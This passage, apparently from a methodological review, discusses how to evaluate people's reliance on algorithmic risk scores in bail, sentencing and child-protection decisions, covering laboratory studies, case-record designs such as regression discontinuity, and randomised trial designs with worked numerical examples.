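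### Real and simulated algorithms

Fifteen of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a working AI system, and the other seven simulated one. In a simulation, the researcher writes the advice and decides where it will be wrong.

Scattering a simulated algorithm's mistakes at random could make people look better at catching mistakes than they would be in practice. Real models tend to go wrong on hard or unusual cases, where people struggle too, but some random mistakes will fall on easy cases where anyone would notice them. A simulation that puts all the mistakes in hard cases would make people look worse at catching them than they would be in practice.

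*A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) divides experiments more finely, into four types. In the first, the AI is only a label. In the second, researchers build a system for the study. In the third, they bring an existing system into a controlled setting, and in the fourth, they study an existing system where people normally use it. Each type is more natural than the one before, but it is harder to run and gives researchers less control. Green and Chen's work belongs to the second type because they built their model for research, although they trained it on real court records.

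Alekseev and Strobel do not rank one type above the others. They cite a review noting that, in many experiments, people's behaviour depended less on the details of the AI than on the idea of dealing with one. An experiment with a simulated algorithm may therefore be adequate for studying whether people welcome algorithmic advice, but it is a poor way to find out whether they can spot a particular tool's mistakes.

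### Colleagues, rules and workload

Laboratory participants nearly always decide alone, using a fixed set of facts. In Catalan prisons, staff fill in RisCanvi's 43 items from records and interviews, and a team makes the final decision. Professionals told Portela and colleagues that they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the prisoner deserves. An experiment with fixed inputs can't reveal this behaviour, and the prison's records would show staff agreeing with the tool when they had overruled it by changing its inputs.

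The psychologists were also concerned that judges might disregard their assessments and go by the score. A psychologist who expects this has a reason to influence the score itself.

Rules can increase reliance even when they leave the decision to the judge. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) is a study of eight judges who used the PSA. They were told in training that they kept full discretion, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed its recommendations. One judge left the training feeling more obliged to follow the recommendations than it required. An evaluator should therefore read the rules and also ask staff what they think the rules are.

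Limited resources can make staff rely less on a tool. If it labels more families as high risk than an office can investigate, staff have to disregard some of the warnings. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes this possibility in its model of judges. Crowd workers in an experiment don't have this limit, so they can label every case high risk.

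### What only a laboratory can do

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked whether people would do better if they saw advice only some of the time. They recruited 1,096 participants, each of whom predicted violations by 50 defendants, and used the same 300 defendants as Green and Chen's 2019 experiment. Participants who received advice always gave their own prediction first. The average rewards, on the same scale as before, were:

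| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When a second model predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the true outcome | 0.825 |

No court could create the last condition, in which advice was perfectly timed, because that requires knowing what each defendant will do, but it is useful as an upper limit. People in that condition did better than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80, so complementarity was at least possible.

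Participants seem to have paid more attention to advice mainly because it came less often, rather than because they recognised when it was well timed. The influence of advice was 0.32 when participants always saw it, 0.77 when the timing was random, and 0.81 when the second model chose the moment. A court might want to test this explanation, but withholding scores at random from real hearings would need a strong justification.

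The second model's practical benefit is less impressive, because someone who answered 30 percent for each of these defendants would earn about 0.78, the same as the model's users.

### Weak statistics

Some critics think artificiality is a smaller problem than poor research practice. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains of small samples, weak theory, and analyses flexible enough to give researchers several chances of finding an effect. Few researchers in this field register their plans in advance. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers Collins has read make their data openly available, and most researchers did not reply to requests for it. These are Collins's impressions from reading several hundred papers, not a systematic count.

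Several of the studies above support the complaint. Portela and colleagues calculated that they needed 88 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but one of their control groups had 17 people, and they had 68 trained participants in total. Zhang and colleagues divided 47 people among four conditions. Results from groups this small may not replicate in another laboratory, let alone carry over to a court.

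*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern when researchers test them on new data. It recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Several of the differences between crowd workers and trained participants in the Catalan study would not be statistically significant at that threshold.

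It makes sense to check whether a result could be due to chance before asking whether it will carry over. Green and Chen's work does fairly well on this check. A second experiment, by Noti and the same Chen, in effect repeated the comparison between the Update condition and unaided prediction. In both experiments, Update closed about 0.6 of the gap between unaided people and the model. However, the second experiment used the same defendants and another group of crowd workers, so it shows that the result is stable but not that it would hold for judges.

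### A worked example: telling judges what happened

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants who learned the outcome after each prediction did worse than those who saw only the score. Should a court therefore avoid telling judges how their cases turned out?

Laboratory studies already disagree about whether learning the outcomes helps or hurts accuracy. It made Lin and colleagues' participants much more accurate on violent crime. Two differences between their study and Green and Chen's probably explain the disagreement. First, Lin and colleagues' participants had no algorithm to consult and greatly overestimated the risk, so they had more to learn from outcomes. Second, the studies scored answers differently. Green and Chen's rule penalizes someone who believes the risk is 30 percent but answers zero, while a yes-or-no count does not, because both count as "no".

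The next step is to go through the differences between Green and Chen's experiment and a court:

| Difference | In court | Likely effect of learning outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The judge has seen many earlier defendants | Weaker, since one more case should matter less |
| Pay and blame | People may blame the judge for a release that ends in violence | Pushes the judge towards caution |
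| Extra information | The judge can look for reasons in the file | Could help or mislead |
| Cases | Only released defendants can fail | A judge who detains too many people gets no correction |
| Pace | Many other cases come between decision and outcome | Weaker |
| Algorithm | The score may be a rank instead of a probability | Unclear, since a rank says less about how common failure is |
| Colleagues | Another judge may handle the missed hearing | Weaker, since the news may not arrive |

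The difference in timing is large. Lin told Yale Scientific that judges making bail decisions wait two years to learn whether a defendant reoffends, and that more often than not they never learn. Without a new way of reporting outcomes to judges, the laboratory finding has little application to bail decisions.

Judges are also likely to hear about a one-sided selection of outcomes. Participants in the experiment learned every outcome, and because about two-thirds of the defendants complied, many participants started giving risk estimates of zero. A judge is more likely to hear about a defendant who commits a serious crime than about the many who return to court without trouble. Overreacting to single cases, as the participants did, would then make the judge's estimates too high instead of too low.

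Finally, judges make decisions rather than state probabilities. If a judge detains people only when the risk seems to be above 60 percent, lowering an estimate from 30 percent to zero doesn't change the decision, but raising one from 50 percent to 70 after one bad experience would lead the judge to detain someone.

The court should therefore not expect the loss of accuracy that Green and Chen measured. It should take seriously the possibility that judges become harsher after a released defendant commits a crime, and it could check its own records for this. If it wants judges to learn from outcomes, it could test giving them regular summaries that include the defendants who complied.

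## Using the records of a system already in use

An agency that has used a risk score for a few years has thousands of decisions on file, made by its own staff about real people. A court, for example, can use its records to check whether its judges became harsher after a released defendant committed a crime. But nobody chose at random who saw the score, or in which cases, so the analyst has to find groups of cases that differ in the score or the recommendation but are otherwise comparable. The claim that they are comparable is called the identifying assumption. Checks on the data can make it more believable, but they can't prove it.

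### The outcomes that nobody sees

Case records contain every decision but not every outcome, a problem called selective labels. It arises in child protection as well as in bail, because when a hotline worker closes a call, no investigator finds out what was happening in the home.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score, so a formula would release them all. The judge also reads the police affidavit, which does not affect the score, and detains 40 of them because of it (the numbers are invented):

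| Affidavit | Defendants | Decision | Would miss court if released | Missed hearings in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing worrying | 60 | Release | 6 | 6 |
| Something worrying | 40 | Detain | 16 | None |

In the records, 6 of the 60 released defendants (10 percent) missed court. An analyst who assumes that the other 40 would have behaved the same way will conclude that the court could release everyone and still have a failure rate of 10 percent. The real rate would be 22 percent, because the judge detained the defendants who were more likely to miss court.

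If the judge instead detains people who would have come back and releases riskier ones, the formula will look worse than it is. Adjusting for the recorded facts fixes neither error, because the judge acted on something the dataset does not contain.

One cautious response is to assume the best and then the worst about the missing outcomes, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried this with bail decisions in a large American city, but the result was almost uninformative because, depending on the assumption, anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm. Unless people are released at random, an analyst needs further assumptions to narrow that range.

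Selective labels are less of a problem for studying what decision-makers did, because the records contain every decision. Studies of case records therefore usually provide stronger evidence about whether a tool changed decisions than about whether it improved them.

### Before and after a law

The simplest design compares decisions before and after an agency changes its rules. A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required risk assessments in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for anyone rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson was the first to study its effects, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give the main figures in a policy brief. If judges had always followed the default, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of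 years it was lower than before the law.

The median judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some judges did so for more than 70 percent and others for almost none.

The 4 points measure the law's effect only if release rates would otherwise have stayed where they were. There is good reason to doubt this in Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that the law was about 150 pages long and also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. With fewer minor cases reaching the jail, the remaining defendants would on average face more serious charges, so the release rate could stay flat even if judges had become more lenient with each kind of defendant. The 4-point estimate may therefore be too low.

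The later fall is even harder to interpret, because more things can change over several years than over a few months. For example, Kentucky used the same version of its algorithm only until mid-2013.

The comparison also does not show what happens when judges get a score for the first time, because Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and many judges were already hearing risk levels before the law required it. The brief does establish that a default set by law, covering most defendants, did not produce the large rise in releases that would have occurred if judges had followed it.

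### Cut-offs in a score

Virginia adopted risk scores statewide in sentencing in its 2003 fiscal year. The legislature wanted to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. Defendants convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence were therefore recommended for "diversion" if their score fell below a cut-off. Diversion meant probation, another community sanction or, for someone who would otherwise go to prison, a shorter stay in jail.

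People who score just below the cut-off are nearly the same as people who score just above it, but the tool recommends diversion only for the first group. Comparing the two groups is called regression discontinuity. In the 2019 version of a study by Stevenson and Doleac, defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges were paying attention to the recommendations, though they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

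This design assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody moves defendants across it. The second assumption can fail when staff filling in the form know the cut-off and adjust their answers to get the result they want, as some in Catalan prisons did. The defendants just below the cut-off would then be those whom officials already wanted to help. An unusually large number of cases just below the cut-off would be a warning sign.

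Regression discontinuity is also narrow in scope. It measures the effect of the recommendation only on people near the line, whose scores are almost equal, and gives no information about someone with a very high score. To find the effect of the whole policy, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change among eligible defendants with the change among defendants whose offences made them ineligible. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that outcomes for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. That assumption would be false if, say, Virginia's judges had been growing more lenient about drug offences in particular.

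In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. In the article's online appendix (2023), the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, from about 19 percent, with a margin of error of about 1 point. These figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a detectable gain in public safety. When Stevenson and Doleac used six or eight years of data instead of four, the estimated rise was about 1 point and statistically significant.

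Judges departed from the tool in a consistent direction. When the same judge sentenced defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the guidelines, young defendants received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's, and black defendants' were about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants. Because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, leniency towards the young removes much of what the score could contribute. In a simulation in the 2019 version where judges follow every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration rises by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with an actual rise of 4 points.

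Stevenson and Doleac think the leniency towards the young reflects a conflict of goals. They also tested two other explanations for the lack of any public safety gain, and neither held up. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years among people near the cut-offs, which is evidence against the idea that prison increases reoffending and so cancels out the benefit of locking up the riskiest people. Poor design of the tool didn't explain the result either. Its AUC was only 0.579, compared with 0.67 for Green and Chen's model, but a machine learning model with far more information reached only 0.591, so little more of the variation in reoffending could be predicted among people convicted of fairly similar offences.

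The conflict of goals is plausible, but sentencing records can't confirm it. A judge who underestimates how often young people reoffend would give the same short sentences as one who knows the risk and is lenient anyway. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask judges for their predictions, as Green and Chen asked their participants.

Virginia's other tool, used for sex offenders, allowed judges to go above the usual sentencing range when a score was high, and it never recommended going below the range. Average sentences still fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism for lenient sentences, because they could point to the score if a defendant reoffended.

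### Recommendations given in some cases only

Albright used the Kentucky law to test this idea of cover. The state's algorithm added up points for factors such as earlier missed hearings and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer told the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the points. The law did not change this calculation, but added a recommendation of "lenient bail", meaning no money bail, for low and moderate risk only. Albright could therefore study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a prediction.

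In Albright's model, a judge who sets money bail risks keeping someone in jail, and a judge who doesn't risks taking the blame for a crime or a missed hearing. Suppose that money bail would keep this defendant in jail with a probability of 50 percent, and that the judge counts detention as a cost of 3. The expected cost is 1.5. If the chance of misconduct without money bail is 20 percent and the blame would cost 10, the expected cost of leniency is 2, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose a recommendation of leniency lets the judge share the blame, which reduces its cost to 7. The expected cost of leniency falls to 1.4 and the judge drops the money bail, although the estimated risk has not changed. (The numbers are invented.)

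Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out the offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations. Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50 percent compared with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 30 percent, for example, would rise to 45 percent. The law should have changed nothing if recommendations only conveyed risk, because judges could already hear the risk levels.

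A second comparison used only cases near the line between 13 and 14 points. Even before the law, a defendant with 13 points might have received more lenient bail than one with 14 just because the officer said "moderate" instead of "high". Albright therefore subtracted the gap at the line before June 2011 from the gap afterwards, and found a relative increase of about 40 percent.

Part of that could still be due to judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the line between 5 and 6 points, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in judges' decisions there, before and after the law, implied that they had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that recommendations alone raised lenient decisions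 by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the high-risk line. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whose low risk should already have been clear to judges without the label. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

This assumes that nothing else in June 2011 affected high-risk cases differently from the rest. The law itself could have done so. If judges took the lack of a recommendation for high-risk defendants as a hint to be strict with them, that strictness would also have widened the gap, and the estimate would be too large.

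There is good evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own, but weaker evidence that they work by reducing blame, because other explanations predict the same change. Kentucky judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, and although "flight risk" was enough, some may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving one. Others may have felt a duty to do what the legislature had asked.

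Albright's large effect and the small one in the policy brief are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Many defendants who have to post money do so and go home. If judges stop asking those people for money, lenient decisions rise sharply but the number of people in jail hardly changes. An evaluator who measured only one of these outcomes would misjudge the law's effect.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

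The data from Kentucky and Virginia show that judges often override the tool's recommendations, but not whether they are right to. Angelova and colleagues tried to find out, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, as defendants did in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

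Some overrides merely reflect a wish to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers had in mind, which is not an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the comparison was with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores:

difference = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm

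Misconduct here means a missed hearing or a new arrest, and a positive difference means that the judge did worse.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is hard to measure because judges detained some of the people it would have released, so nobody observed how they would have behaved. This is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate the rate. Defendants are assigned to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 80 percent and 12 percent of those released misbehave. A second judge releases 90 percent and has a misconduct rate of 13 percent, and a third releases 95 percent and has a rate of 13.5 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, which is the estimated misconduct rate for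 the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained. Repeating this for groups with different maximum scores gives an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 percent did worse than a rule that released people at random. The averages are consistent with the second figure. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among released defendants, and it would have been an estimated 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, those they detained would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released, though with a wide margin of error.

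The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, which would be evidence of complementarity in a real court. But the estimate of 90 percent has a standard error of 6 points, so the data are consistent with no judge beating the algorithm and also with one in five doing so. The evidence is stronger that differences between judges last, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

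One of the method's three assumptions is that cases reach judges more or less at random within a shift, and the defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges. Another is that the line can be extended to a release rate of 100 percent. This would fail if the last few people whom even lenient judges detain are far more dangerous than the others. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse.

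The third assumption is that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires this, so the method suits bail better than sentencing, where a judge may also consider blame. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, or go easier on parents with jobs. But the results were similar for each type of misconduct, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every subgroup of defendants examined. The study also counts defendants who can't pay money bail as detained, so some "overrides" may reflect the defendant's inability to pay rather than the judge's view of the risk.

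To see what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into two groups. They called a judge "high-skill" if the probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so the group includes some who probably were worse. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts in its score, but they used other information differently. Low-skill judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to use money bail, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug treatment. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

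Angelova and colleagues used the same records to study how judges react after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, and the effect had gone by the fourth. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not fall among the rest, though the difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant.

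These results are weaker evidence than they seem on whether courts should show judges a score, because every judge in the study had one. The study compared judges using the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and nobody knows how the same judges would have done without it. These judges also generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes and usually had no prosecutor present. Judges who question defendants and hear lawyers argue might have more useful information to add.

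### What happens before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, asked whether public scrutiny leads judges to use an algorithm better. Just before a competitive election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election. Defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

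Angelova and colleagues compare the change among judges facing an election with the change among other judges, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This assumption could fail if the judges facing an election began hearing different kinds of cases during the election period, so the researchers also tracked defendants' scores and charges throughout it.

The result fits Albright's idea that judges use recommendations as protection, since a judge who followed a recommendation to detain is hard to attack as soft on crime. It is hard to reconcile with the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, because fewer overrides should then have reduced misconduct. Perhaps the period was too short, or the extra detentions too few, to change the overall misconduct rate. An agency that monitored only how often judges followed the tool would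 have recorded an improvement before each election.

### A fault in the Allegheny County score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a score from 1 to 20 to the workers who answer its child protection hotline. The score reflected the risk that a child would be the subject of another call or would have to leave home. If the predicted risk of leaving home was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wanted to close the call needed a supervisor's approval.

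The county later discovered that its database had wrongly returned zeros for some facts, such as a family's history with public services, so workers had seen some wrong scores. No ethics board would allow researchers to plant such errors in real cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

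Workers responded to the tool by changing which kinds of calls they investigated. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45 percent after the tool was introduced, but among calls whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label, it rose from 58 to 71 percent.

However, the workers did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 percent of the calls labelled mandatory on screen, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault had made a score too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, against about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. This suggests that the workers chose well, although the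 same agency decides whether to offer services, so receiving them is not a direct measure of harm to a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' comparison assumes that the recalculated score is what the screen should have shown on the day. But some mismatches arose because records change as a case develops, not because of the fault. For example, an investigation may reveal that the likely abuser is someone other than the person first named. A family might then look "underestimated" because workers had investigated it, even if a low score had not prompted the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that these mismatches mattered less than the fault.

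Even if the recalculated scores are right, the pattern does not show that anyone noticed an error. A worker who ignored the score and judged each call from the conversation and the family's file would also investigate more of the underestimated families, because those families were at higher risk. Workers also investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, which fits this explanation. This suggests the fault did little harm, but it also makes the rise from 58 to 71 percent harder to attribute to the displayed score. Perhaps the launch led workers to read the files of high-risk families more carefully.

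Workers' freedom to override does not seem to have widened racial gaps in Allegheny. After the launch, the share of calls investigated fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that should have been labeled mandatory, the share rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. In Kentucky, by contrast, an earlier paper by Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for black defendants than for white ones. But the Allegheny figures only compare the office's decisions before and after the launch. To measure the effect of discretion, an analyst would have to calculate which calls the office would have investigated if it had followed the score in every case, and compare the racial gap under that rule with the actual gap.

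### Why Allegheny County differs from the laboratory

Green and Chen concluded from their experiments that it is unrealistic to expect people to notice when a score is wrong. The Allegheny workers seem to be a counterexample, for several possible reasons.

Professional experience and real stakes don't seem to be enough to explain the difference. The workers had screened calls for years without a score, and a mistake could leave a child in danger. But the bail judges were also professionals making serious decisions, and most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Experienced judges did no better than new ones.

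Extra information is a more plausible explanation for the difference. The workers heard the call and could open the family's records, whereas Green and Chen's participants had almost no information beyond what the model used. But the judges also had extra information, and most of them used it badly, so access to it can't be the whole explanation.

The most convincing explanation is that "wrong" meant different things in different studies. In Allegheny County, the computer had calculated wrong scores from incorrect information, and workers could open a file containing the correct information. In Green and Chen's experiments, a score was wrong if it did not match what the defendant later did, and the profile may have contained no sign of the error. Angelova and colleagues also judged decisions by later behaviour, which may be why the bail judges look more like the laboratory participants than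 the hotline workers.

On this explanation, staff can protect an agency against faulty data and still do worse than the algorithm when the data are sound. Some evidence from courts suggests that people only partly resist faulty recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that officials had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too lenient.

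Both settings could provide a direct test. In the laboratory, researchers could corrupt one input to a score, leave the correct value in the profile, and see whether participants correct for the error. In Allegheny County, the workers who coped with the fault had learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The county could compare the two groups the next time its data contain errors.

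## Designing a trial on real cases

A trial randomises whether staff see the algorithm's output, so evaluators don't have to search the records for comparable cases. They still have to choose whether to randomise single cases, the people who decide them, whole teams or periods of time.

### Cases, people, teams or periods

If the evaluator randomises cases, each judge sees the score for some defendants and not for others. Each judge's strictness then affects both groups equally, so even a court with one judge can run a trial, as Dane County did. Randomising cases is also easy to organise. For example, a hospital can show the advice only for patients with even record numbers, as Wang and Baiocchi mention. But anyone who knows that rule can predict which patients will get the advice, so a concealed random list is safer.

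The drawback is that the same person keeps switching between deciding with the algorithm and without it. Few offices would work that way after adopting a tool.

Randomising decision-makers is closer to real adoption, because half the judges see the score in every case and half never see it. However, judges differ a good deal. With only six, the three strictest could end up in the same group, and the trial would then mostly measure their strictness.

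Randomising teams or whole sites makes sense when colleagues affect one another. Doctors talk to each other about a new tool and compete for the same beds. If an alert leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for the patients of doctors without the alert. Those patients do worse because of the tool, which makes the tool look better than it is. Assigning whole hospitals avoids this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

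An office can also switch the tool on for everyone in some weeks and off in others, in random order. This suits a hotline where all staff share one queue. But habits from the "on" weeks may persist into the "off" weeks, and a holiday or a police operation may fall in one kind of week by chance.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, of which 189 randomised decision-makers, 52 randomised single decisions and 11 randomised groups of decision-makers. Trials that randomised single decisions had a median of about 28 decision-makers, compared with about 100 in trials that randomised decision-makers.

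### When one case affects the next

Randomising cases gives misleading results if seeing the algorithm's output in one case changes how the same person decides other cases, an effect called spillover. This probably happened in Green and Chen's experiments, where participants who had seen the algorithm's earlier estimates made better first guesses in new cases. A judge who learns from scores in this way will also decide better when the score is hidden. The difference between cases with and without a visible score then shrinks, and the trial understates the benefit.

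The design of the trial may also change how much attention a judge pays to the score, as Raji and Liu (2025) describe in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability of following a recommendation that differs from what the judge would have done alone. They then model three ways this responsiveness could change.

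Their exposure model assumes that people like to use the same procedure in every case, so they tend to disregard information they get only some of the time. In its simplest version, a judge follows every recommendation if the score has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases, and ignores the recommendations if it hasn't.

Suppose that share is 60 percent. The judge would detain 30 of every 100 defendants without the score and 20 if following the recommendations. The court shows the score in a random half of cases. The share of cases in which the judge has seen the score stays near 50 percent, though it may exceed 60 percent by chance in the first few cases. The judge therefore ignores the score and detains about 30 percent of defendants in both halves. The court finds almost no effect and abandons the tool. If it had shown the score in every case, detention would have fallen to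 20 percent.

The other two models work in the opposite direction. In the capacity model, judges respond less as they see more high-risk scores, because they can act on only a limited number. In the trust model, they respond less as they see more mistakes.

In the gradual versions of the three models, responsiveness rises or falls in a straight line. The table below is based on invented numbers: following every recommendation would change the detention rate by 10 percentage points, half of all scores are high-risk, and a quarter are mistaken.

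| Model | Responsiveness | Effect if half of cases show the score | Effect if all cases show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.5 + 0.4 × share of cases with a score shown | 7 points | 9 points |
| Capacity | 0.5 − 0.4 × share with a high-risk score shown | 4 points | 3 points |
| Trust | 0.5 − 0.4 × share with a mistaken score shown | 4.5 points | 4 points |

In the exposure row, for instance, responsiveness during the trial is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the detention rate changes by 7 of the possible 10 points. A trial that randomises cases would understate the effect of full use in the exposure model and overstate it in the others. An evaluator who doesn't know which model fits the staff can't tell whether the trial's estimate is too low or too high.

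How seriously to take this depends on whether real judges behave like the models. Raji and Liu base the models on research in psychology and other fields, but they acknowledge that the evidence on capacity is mixed, because overloaded people sometimes rely on an algorithm more. The trust model applies only if people learn the outcome of one case before deciding the next, which may happen in a clinic but rarely happens at bail hearings.

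They also ran simulations that reassigned cases from the Dane County data to imaginary judges. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the score's estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The estimated effect on whether decisions were correct usually changed far less. Because they programmed the judges to follow the models, the simulations show only how large the distortion could be.

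Testing for spillover afterwards may not reveal it. Imai and colleagues tested for it in Dane County and found none, but Raji and Liu argue that this kind of test could not detect an exposure effect. The test compares different orderings of cases with and without the score, but after enough cases, a judge has seen the score in close to 50 percent of them, whatever the order.

An evaluator can detect an exposure effect by varying the share of cases in which each judge sees the score. Economists use a similar design to study job-seekers who compete for the same vacancies. They first assign each local labour market a share of job-seekers to help, then choose whom to help at random. A court could show the score to some judges in 30 percent of their cases and to others in 90 percent. If the score changes decisions more in the second group, the frequency with which judges see it probably affects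 how they respond to it.

### Four effects instead of one

Even when staff see the score in every case, its effect may change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi separate this change into four effects, all measured at the same point in the trial. Suppose that six months in, the rates of correct decisions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions |
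|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 78% |
| Has used it throughout | 74% |
| Used it throughout until now, when the office withdrew it | 66% |

The four effects are differences between these rates:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 74 − 70 | +4 points |
| Immediate | 78 − 70 | +8 points |
| Habituation | 74 − 78 | −4 points |
| Skilling | 66 − 70 | −4 points |

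The global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, matters most for deciding whether to adopt the tool. A one-day pilot would measure only the immediate effect, which here is twice as large as the global effect.

A negative habituation effect could mean that staff have stopped checking the advice or that they have stopped reading it. These problems need different remedies, and the rates don't show which has happened, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing staff as well. In other offices, the tool could make decisions worse at first and better with practice. Staff should then practise on realistic cases before they use it on real ones.

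The skilling effect measures how working with the tool changes people's own ability. A positive value would mean that staff had learned from the tool. The effect matters whenever the system goes down, and it is a particular concern in medicine, where there is some evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

In this example, a trial that randomised cases would overstate the benefit of the advice. Each person would see the advice in some cases and not in others, so after six months the evaluator would be comparing roughly 74 percent with 66 percent. The apparent benefit would be 8 points, double the global effect, because the loss of skill would lower the results in the cases without advice. This assumes that seeing the advice in half of cases changes people as much as seeing it in all of them. If it changed them half as much, the evaluator would be comparing 76 percent with 68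 percent, and the difference would still be 8 points.

A benefit can also shrink for reasons other than habituation, and an evaluator can't tell which is responsible unless some people start using the tool later than others. Suppose a tool raised accuracy by 8 points in its first month and by 4 in its sixth. If people who start in the sixth month still gain 8, habituation explains the decline. If they gain only 4, something else must have changed, such as the mix of cases.

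Only 51 of the 274 trials tested whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost access to it, even though every trial had at least one person who used the algorithm more than once. An AI tool, Elicit, extracted the data for the review, and only one person checked its work, correcting 36 entries on this question. The count may therefore be slightly off, but most trials clearly did not test for these effects.

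### The stepped double wedge

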